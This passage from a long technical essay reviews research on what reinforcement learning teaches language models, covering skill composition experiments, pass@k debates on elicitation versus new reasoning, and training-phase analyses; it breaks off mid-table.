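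Much of this trade is secret. Outsiders generally don't know which tasks a particular model trained on, or how much that training improved its performance on other tasks. Even the sellers often can't tell whether a customer uses an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. The interviews are good evidence that targeted training is widespread, but they provide little evidence about how it affects a model.

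### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats this trade as evidence that models generalise poorly. His argument has four steps:

1. Laboratories pay to build many separate skills into their models, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel.
2. People don't need this. Nobody has to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use, because people can learn on the job.
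3. If models will soon learn that way too, building the skills in beforehand is pointless. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent. By AGI he means something like AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.
4. Laboratories keep paying, so they apparently expect models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job.

Patel illustrates the second step with a biologist who had recently been checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job, adapted to how one laboratory prepares its slides. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current practice to the expert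 systems era, when developers paid experts to turn their thinking into code.

Patel considers the reply that even a model able to learn on the job should learn common skills during training, because the developer then pays only once for all copies of the model. Rough arithmetic with the prices above supports this reply for widely used software. Suppose training requires a $300,000 replica of a complex product and 300 tasks. Each task costs $2,000 to write and about $2,400 in computing to train on, according to an estimate from the company Mechanize that Barber and Denain cite for the computing. The total is $1.62 million, or $1.62 each for a million users, so the training would be worth paying for even if each user's copy of the model could learn the program by itself for $5. If the skill were instead a single laboratory's own way of preparing slides, the same total divided among its 50 staff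 would be $32,400 each.

This weakens the fourth step. Paying to teach models common software makes sense whether or not they generalise well, and a company that expects models to learn better in a few years still needs something to sell now. Patel accepts that building in fluency with browsers and terminals makes sense. His stronger point is that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which models have no robust, efficient way to learn. We can't tell from spending figures how well a trained model would cope with such work, because that depends on how far its skills transfer.

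A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that training in enough diverse environments might give models a general ability to act in unfamiliar situations, much as pretraining gave them a common-sense understanding of the world. If so, training in more environments should improve a model's performance in one it has never seen, even if the added environments have little in common with the new one.

### Three degrees of transfer

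Imagine that a developer rewards a model for subtracting numbers and, separately, for reading calendars. The gains could spread to three different distances.

| What improves | Example | Skill account | Stage account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trained tasks | Subtraction; reading calendars | Expected if combining skills has to be learned too | Expected if the model did not reorganise |
| New combinations of trained skills | Days left until a postponed concert | Expected if the model has learned to combine skills | Expected after a reorganisation |
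| Unrelated domains | A logic puzzle with no numbers | Not expected, unless the domains share a skill | Expected after a reorganisation |

If a model improves only on the tasks it was trained on, the stage account could still be right, since the training may have been too narrow to cause a reorganisation. Improvement on new combinations of skills fits both accounts, but its size is informative. A model that gets each skill right 90 percent of the time should answer about 81 percent of the concert questions correctly, by the same multiplication as in the ten-step example. A much lower score would mean that combining the two skills is a separate difficulty.

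The accounts differ most over transfer to unrelated domains, but elicitation could also produce gains there. A model that learns to write out every step and finish each solution would probably improve at logic puzzles too, without any internal reorganisation.

### Teaching f and g, then testing f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested new combinations with 25 functions that transform strings of letters. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Applying them in that order turns "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did.

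In the first phase, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the definition of one function at a time and collected its correct answers. They then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so that it had to memorise what each name meant. In the second phase, they trained copies of the model in different ways, using only some of the functions. They tested each copy on combinations of the other functions, which it had learned in the first phase but had not practised in the second.

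| Second-phase training | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% |

If its errors were independent, the model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions would score about 81 percent on pairs and 73 percent on triples. It scored far lower, so being able to apply each function alone was not enough. Part of the gap could come from longer strings. One function puts double angle brackets around every character, which turns ten letters into 50 characters and makes the next function harder to apply. But when another model classified the trained model's mistakes on triples, more than half of the answers had ignored the combination altogether, for instance by applying only one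 function.

Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated that mistake, and most of the remaining wrong answers came from misapplying a single function. Accuracy on combinations of four functions also rose, from about 1 to 15 percent, although the model had never trained on more than two at once. Accuracy still fell faster with depth than it would if errors were independent. In that case, a score of 64 percent on pairs would imply about 80 percent per function and 51 percent on triples, but the model scored only 27 percent on triples.

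Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same problems, and both trained on the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning used only the correct attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also made the failed ones less probable. That may be why reinforcement learning was better at removing the habit of stopping after one function. However, the learning rates also differed, and reinforcement learning used fresh attempts for every update while fine-tuning collected them in rounds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

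Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. This is plausible, but the first phase may have created some of the difficulty. Its 116,000 examples all involved a single function, which could have taught the model to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs would then have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Researchers could check this by asking the model to combine functions whose definitions are in the prompt, both before and after the first phase. (Yuan and colleagues also compare the models over many attempts at each problem, which bears on the separate dispute over pass@k.)

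### When combinations don't follow

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a conflicting result with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a smaller open model. They invented a number system with 11 symbols and fine-tuned the model on problems where it either applied a series of operations to a known number or worked out an unknown starting number from the result. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on these longer chains if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, but no improvement if it had included only separate problems.

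Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with the experiment on string functions. A likely explanation is that Yuan's model started with chains of two, which it could sometimes get right, while theirs started with chains of at least three. If nearly every attempt fails, GRPO has almost no successes to compare with the failures. If so, reinforcement learning on chains of two should have worked as a first step, even without examples in the fine-tuning data.

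The same group found that more training on problems of the same difficulty didn't help models solve longer ones. They had fine-tuned some models to use only one solution method, on problems with two to five operations. More reinforcement learning on problems of that length slightly lowered those models' accuracy on problems with six to nine operations. A model that had learned only to work backwards from the result fell from 24.5 to 18.4 percent. With reinforcement learning on the longer problems instead, it reached 50.8 percent.

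Results on ordinary mathematics follow a similar pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems that tests several kinds of generalisation, researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of skills, without including any problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69 percent, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training never rewarded combining skills.

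*Composition-RL* (2026) takes the opposite approach, joining existing problems so that a model needs the answer to one before it can solve the next. The researchers trained four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of joined problems and tested them on chains of three. The models' accuracy on these chains ranged from 40 to 70 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems, and from 69 to 80 percent after training on pairs. Yuan and colleagues name their reliance on synthetic tasks as a limitation, and this study found a similar effect on more natural problems. Some of the gain may still come from the models getting used to the unusual format.

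Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model trained with reinforcement learning generalised to problems with more numbers and to arrangements of operations it had not seen. It mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and it remained weak when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because it writes from left to right and must commit to the first number before working out the rest. A general ability to combine skills would probably be less uneven.

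### Training on the parts or on the whole

A developer who can't test every combination has to decide whether to train on separate operations or complete tasks. He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used data structures, the standard ways for programs to organise information, because a program can check every answer exactly.

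A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3 4B Instruct on single operations and another on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

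Training on single operations often improved performance on them but gave little or no gain on composed tasks. Training on composed tasks substantially improved performance on those tasks and worked about as well for single operations as training on them directly. The difference was larger when tasks mixed insertions with deletions than when they repeated insertions. Two other open models showed the same asymmetry on the mixed tasks.

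The difference was greatest for segment trees. To build one, the model repeatedly halves a list, summarises the halves and merges the summaries, so it has to retrieve results from much earlier in its work. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the individual operations. But as the lists got longer, the version trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero accuracy on the whole construction. The version trained on composed tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

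He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails at a composed task:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-operation training problems, and C is larger when composed tasks lead to situations that are rare in that training. Even if the training covers those situations as well as possible, C equals the number of operations, so an error rate of 1 percent guarantees only that a task with 20 operations fails at most 20 percent of the time. When errors are concentrated in particular situations, composed tasks can fail much more often than the average error rate suggests. For example, a model might insert numbers into a list perfectly unless the list already has 19 items. It would be right 95 percent of the time on an even mix of lists with 0 to 19 items, but would fail every time it had to build a list of 20. Conversely, a mistake in the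 first operation usually ruins the answer, so a model that does well on composed tasks must be good at single operations, at least those that come first.

A composed problem contains several operations, so the model trained on composed tasks got more practice per training step, which weakens the comparison. But more practice alone can't explain the result on segment trees, where accuracy on the individual operations was already nearly perfect.

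In a pilot study, He and colleagues found the same asymmetry when models had to call software tools. Models trained on requests that needed one call generalised poorly to requests that needed several. Tool calling is closer to real use than the string experiment, but the calls needed for one request needn't depend on one another. The models may just have learned to stop after one call, as the model in the string experiment may have learned to stop after one function.

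These experiments mostly support the skill account, if combining operations counts as a separate skill. They also complicate that account, because the model can apply this skill to operations it never practised together.

### Transfer to other domains

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether learning to combine string functions helped with Countdown. They fine-tuned some models on both single string functions and two-number Countdown problems, but gave no model reinforcement learning on Countdown. On three-number problems, accuracy averaged about 17 percent after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions raised it to 35 percent. On four-number problems, the model that had practised pairs reached about 6 percent, while the others were near zero.

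This is the best evidence here for transfer to a different domain, since reversing a string has almost nothing to do with arithmetic. The comparison with training on single functions also makes it unlikely that just any reinforcement learning would have worked as well. But a model that had practised pairs of string functions without the basic Countdown training failed completely. The model could presumably already add and subtract, so the Countdown examples may also have taught it how to search for a solution or present an answer. Working through several steps in order also helps with both tasks, so the result could equally reflect a useful habit or a new internal organisation. Yuan and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't look for a change in the model's circuits.

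Other evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues cite Logic-RL, in which training on logic puzzles improved results on mathematics problems, and Guru, in which domains that were more common in pretraining gained more from training on other domains. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities. A study by He and colleagues found only modest gains when models had to work with data in several dimensions, or recognise a data-structure problem in a story about clinical appointments. The second result counts more against a general ability, because the models had trained on the underlying problem.

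The Countdown result is only partly encouraging for Patel's biologist. Learning to combine skills in one domain may help a model combine them in another, so developers might not need to train every combination. But the model still needs the new domain's basic skills, such as telling a macrophage from a similar-looking dot on one laboratory's slides. If it can't learn that from a short explanation and a few corrections, practice at combining other skills is unlikely to help.

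## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or draws it out

Reinforcement learning on problems that combine two string functions also made a model better at combining four. The model may have learned something new or become more reliable at something it already did occasionally. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by measuring accuracy on a single attempt, so they give a model many attempts at the same problem before and after training.

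### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.98^64) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

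pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 percent. (Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula gives 44 percent, and this shortcut is too low on average.) A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

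| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,024 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 73% | almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 17% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |

A model that repeatedly fails a problem may still be able to solve it. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, its true success rate could be near 0.3 percent, since a model with that rate would fail every time in about 5 percent of such tests. By the same standard, after 64 failures the true rate could be as high as 4.6 percent.

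A model can also get a correct answer by luck. Several of the experiments below use the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 256 random guesses at a problem, the chance of getting the right answer at least once is about 23 percent.

### The argument for elicitation

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that RLVR mainly draws out what a base model can already do. Their argument has four premises:

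1. If RLVR taught new reasoning, the trained model would solve problems that the base model can't solve even in many attempts.
2. Trained models do better on one attempt, but base models catch up and overtake them after tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.
3. The base models' rare successes are mostly real solutions and not lucky guesses.
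4. The solutions that trained models write are already reasonably probable under the base model.

They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely, and that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent, while its average pass@64 falls from 86 to 50 percent.

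The evidence for the third premise is fairly good. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems. They also found one for five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge. They report that the curves cross in the same way in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test.

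The first premise depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution if k were astronomically large, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible in practice. The argument is therefore convincing for the problems the base models solved, but it doesn't show that RLVR could never take a model further.

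The fourth premise relies on perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token. A long solution can have low perplexity even if it depends on a few choices that the base model would rarely make.

### What the base model already does

Reasoning models often check a result or backtrack after a mistake. If base models do this too, it is more plausible that training only makes them do it more reliably. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of reflection in the base model's correct AIME solutions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gandhi and others for the claim that base models already backtrack and verify.

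Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, cite the same paper for the opposite hypothesis, that training may produce entirely new abilities. Their own experiment tests the question more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder (a small network that describes a model's internal activity with a few features at a time) to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories of operation, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that can be added to the base model's internal activity to push the model towards that kind of sentence.

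They then let the base model write while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add. They measured how much of the benefit of training this recovered:

R = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy).

The average on mathematics problems was about 76 percent for four models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, although the vectors affected only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. It was 11 percent for four models trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, and that distillation adds new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation could extend what a model can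 solve.

The 76 percent is strong evidence that the base model can do much of the reasoning. But the hybrid still needs the reasoning model to decide when each operation is useful, and this may be a large part of reasoning well. For example, a student who knows how to check a subtraction must also learn to notice when a result looks wrong.

### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues examined those decisions token by token. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.00 to 19.32 percent. They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4 percent of positions.

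| What wrote the solution | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model usually began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain from training. This surprising benefit from a word with no mathematical content supports the view that reinforcement learning draws out reasoning the base model already has. The exact share is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" recovered only 17 percent and the base model's score varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 percent across runs.

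The other replacements recovered more of the gain, and simple rules couldn't reproduce their effect. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.48 percent. In the successful solutions they examined, only 2.6 percent of the replacements were opening or reflective words such as "Wait", and most were ordinary changes of wording.

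Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a lot even though 96 percent of the tokens came from the base model, because most tokens in a solution are easy to predict. They finish a word, repeat a number from the question or follow from the previous line, so even models of very different ability would agree on many of them. In the apple problem, one wrong token could turn 23 − 20 into 23 + 20 and make the answer wrong even if the model did everything else correctly.

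A replaced token also affects every token after it. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. At 4 percent, that is about 250 replacements in an average solution. The trained model chose each replacement based on the whole solution up to that point, so the 4 percent can contain much of what it learned.

A useful control would be to borrow tokens from a model that has certainly learned more, such as a much larger one. If about 4 percent of its tokens also recovered most of the difference, the small percentage would be a poor measure of how much a model had learned.

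Zhang and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with replaced tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows match what Yue and colleagues found, because the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts. But the mixture solved more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's pass@256 understates how useful its choices are. Training also made the model's solutions less varied, and the mixture partly avoided this. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval, −0.3 to 10.7 points, includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates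 solutions unavailable to the base model.

### Following features through training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activity from the base model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the changes were small and gradual, with no sign of a sudden reorganisation, and were concentrated in the last layers. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, line breaks and the marks around formulas.

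Much of the early improvement came from formatting. The reward required the model to put its answer inside a special tag, but the base model often gave the right number without using the tag. Du and colleagues therefore scored answers both with and without this requirement.

| | Correct and in the tag | Correct, ignoring the tag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Base model with the growing features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
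| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Du and colleagues report that adding these features to the base model recovers around 80 percent of the performance gain. That gain consists mostly of using the tag, so the figure doesn't show that elicitation accounts for 80 percent of an improvement in reasoning.

Another test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This fits elicitation, but the test was easy to pass because the base model already solved these problems in 23.5 percent of single attempts on average. Training had therefore not taken the model far beyond what it could already do. In another comparison, worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 76.0 percent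 that the trained model scored without them. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the examples helped much less than training did.

Longer training gave a different result. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy scored without regard to the tag rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues call this a modest genuine gain in reasoning. The confidence intervals in their main test imply that it had about 120 problems. On a test of that size, the gain would be 13 problems, so it needs replication. The base model may also have already been able to solve those problems occasionally.

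One study found a group of features that a trained model needs for arithmetic. Suppressing them lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 percent but left its performance on logical deduction almost unchanged. Adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The features seem to belong to a computation that the model has to sustain while it writes. Their small effect on logical deduction fits the account of reasoning as trained skills better than the account of it as a general stage.

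### Evidence that training can go further

RLVR struggles with the hardest problems because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by adjusting the training problems to the model's current ability.

They first gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem. They then chose 20 problems that it had rarely or never solved, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on a range of problems that included difficult ones but still produced some successes. They repeated this three times with each of five models.

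On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models, while with ordinary RLVR it was 0.5 points lower. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the newly trained model solved 226. Unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the newly trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

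The contrast with ordinary RLVR is strong evidence that the training method matters, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning by itself, since the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. Some of the 226 may also have been within reach. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 28 percent of the time, and would probably succeed in another 256 attempts.

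There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The count includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that model's benchmark scores imply about 53. Without this model, the result is 173 of 452. More seriously, some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 23.3 percent within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base solved about 20 percent of problems from the same competition in one attempt, and 68 percent of their larger AIME set within 256. The models or settings may differ, but if something like a short output limit lowered the starting models' scores, part of the gain could come from learning to finish an answer.

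In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. These resemble the two-hop questions about Ana's teacher, except that the model can write down the intermediate result. Zhai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 problems, using either GRPO or fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, and gave each copy 64 attempts at every test question.

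| 100 questions per row | Solved before training | Solved after GRPO | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics without search, not trained | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

On dependent searches, the starting model scored 36.3 percent with one attempt and the trained model 33.5 percent, but the trained model overtook it at around four attempts and its lead then grew. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more reliable, the trained model's advantage should be largest on the first attempt.

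However, these numbers are small, and the mathematics row shows that three problems can change in each direction even when the total stays the same. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22 percent of the time. The two kinds of search question together have ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time under the same assumption, which is some evidence of a real effect. The comparison between training methods is clearer, because on dependent searches the model trained with GRPO solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO model missed.

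Zhai and colleagues describe the newly solved questions as outside the starting model's ability at any number of attempts, but sixty-four failures aren't enough to show that. They explain the change as training shifting probability towards strategies the model already had, mainly in how it uses the information it finds. If so, the model can now solve some questions that it previously solved very rarely, if at all, without learning a fundamentally new strategy.

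### What counts as new

Part of the disagreement comes from using different tests of whether something is new.

| Measure | What counts as new | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | A problem the base model fails in all k attempts | Very rare successes look impossible |
| Perplexity under the base model | A solution the base model finds improbable | A low average can hide a few decisive choices |
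| Borrowed tokens or added vectors | A gain that small changes to the base model can't reproduce | The changes can contain what the trained model learned |
| Internal features | A feature the base model lacks | Old features can take part in a new computation |

Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it has about a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 97 percent, the model will solve the problem 54 percent of the time. Measured by pass@1,024, this is a new ability, even though training only made the model reliable at steps it could already do.

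Researchers could test whether training taught the model a missing step or made it more reliable at steps it could already do. They could take a problem that the model solves only after training, give the base model a correct solution up to each step, and sample many continuations. If the base model sometimes produced the correct next step from every point, training would have made it reliable enough to finish. If it almost never got past one particular step, and the trained model usually did, that would be much better evidence of a new skill.

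When predicting what a model will be able to do, whether reinforcement learning adds a skill or draws it out can matter less than how often the model succeeds. A developer who gives a base model one attempt at a hazardous task may only see it fail, even if reinforcement learning could later make it succeed routinely. Allowing more attempts or testing the steps separately would give a better warning.

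## How reasoning changes while it is being trained

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning shows what training changed, but not in what order. If post-training has developmental stages of its own, they should appear in checkpoints saved during training. Several groups report such stages, based mostly on the text that models write.

### Reliable execution, then more varied plans

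In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed eight models through reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics problems. They report two overlapping phases. A model first becomes more reliable at execution, which includes arithmetic, substitution and formatting. Later gains come mostly from better planning, such as choosing an approach or going back after a mistake.

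To measure this, they automatically sorted tokens into planning and execution. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, on the assumption that planning phrases, unlike the details of a calculation, recur across many problems. A token counts as planning if it belongs to one of these phrases, such as "let's double-check", and as execution otherwise. In a solution to the apple problem, "23 − 20 = 3" would be execution.

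They then calculated two kinds of entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, with the same formula:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For token entropy, the p's are the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose that after "23 − 20 =" a model gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and four wrong numbers 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.23. If training raises the probability of "3" to 0.96 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.22. For what Wang and colleagues call semantic entropy, the p's are the shares of the different planning phrases in the model's solutions. Semantic entropy is 0.69 if the model uses two phrases equally often, and 2.08 if it uses eight equally often. A model can therefore become more certain of almost every token while its plans become more varied.

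In several models, perplexity on execution tokens fell steeply and soon levelled off, while semantic entropy, accuracy and solution length kept rising for much longer. The text following a given planning phrase stayed about as varied as before, which suggests that the models were trying more kinds of plan rather than more ways of carrying out each one.

The sorting is crude, however. The published list of planning phrases includes single words such as "but", "so" and "now", while choosing the right formula counts as execution unless the model announces it with a listed phrase. In Zhang and colleagues' token-borrowing experiment, most replacements in successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording, so important decisions may well fall outside the list. Wang and colleagues found that the semantic entropy curve stayed the same when they dropped 30 percent of the phrases at random, so the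 result doesn't depend on a few phrases, but the list may still fail to capture planning.

Lower perplexity also means that a model is more confident, not necessarily that it is more accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort failed solutions by their main cause and found that planning errors fell more than other errors in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall at all, which is odd if execution had become reliable first. This may be because GPT-4o assigned only one cause to each failure. A solution with a bad plan and a wrong calculation may have counted as a planning error until the plan improved, and as a calculation error afterwards.

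The order of the phases also varied. In four of the models, the first phase, execution, was brief or absent. Llama 3.1 8B became more confident in its execution, but its plans never became more varied, and its accuracy stalled and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models skip the execution phase because they already have the basic skills. If so, the phases depend on which skills a model still lacks, as we would expect if reasoning is a set of trained skills.

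They also tested the idea by changing GRPO. For planning tokens only, they replaced the score A with A + 0.2|A|, so that a score of 1 became 1.2 and a score of −1 became −0.8. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 31.0 percent accuracy with this change, compared with 24.9 percent under ordinary GRPO, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 8.3 percent, compared with 8.9. This fits the claim that emphasising plans helps only a model that can carry them out. But the modified rule encourages planning phrases even when they are equally common in successes and failures, so some of the gain could come from a side effect, such as longer solutions.

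### Why phases in the text are not yet internal stages

Entropy and length depend on how researchers run the training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on entropy: the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, the number of updates that use attempts from an older version of the model, and the diversity of the training data. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) adds that average token entropy mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and reasoning with formatting. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating planning from execution. But they also doubled the limit on solution length whenever the model hit it too often during training, which may explain part of the growth in length.

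Other accounts of training phases disagree about how solution length changes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes a two-stage pattern in which solutions first get shorter and then longer. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, by Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), reports nearly the reverse. They use a theory of how people acquire skills to divide training into four stages. Solutions lengthen as accuracy improves, then shorten while accuracy stays high, as if the model no longer needed the written steps. They call this use of the stages interpretive rather than diagnostic. They also report training for 100 iterations and analysing the model every 50, which leaves very few checkpoints for telling four stages apart. Both patterns may be real for particular models and tasks, but if so, length alone can't identify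 a stage.

Two phases can even come from one unchanging learning rule. Hu and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis in which reinforcement learning first strengthens choices the model already makes often, and reaches better but rarer choices only after long exploration. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. In an idealised update that Wang and colleagues describe, each choice's probability is multiplied by e^A, where A is its advantage over the average. If the model repeats this update for t rounds, the probability of approach i becomes proportional to

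pᵢ e^(rᵢt),

where pᵢ is its starting probability and rᵢ is how often it succeeds. Suppose a model starts with an ordinary approach that works 60 percent of the time, a rare approach that works 95 percent of the time, and a bad one that never works.

| Round | Uses the ordinary approach | Uses the rare approach | Overall accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 18% |
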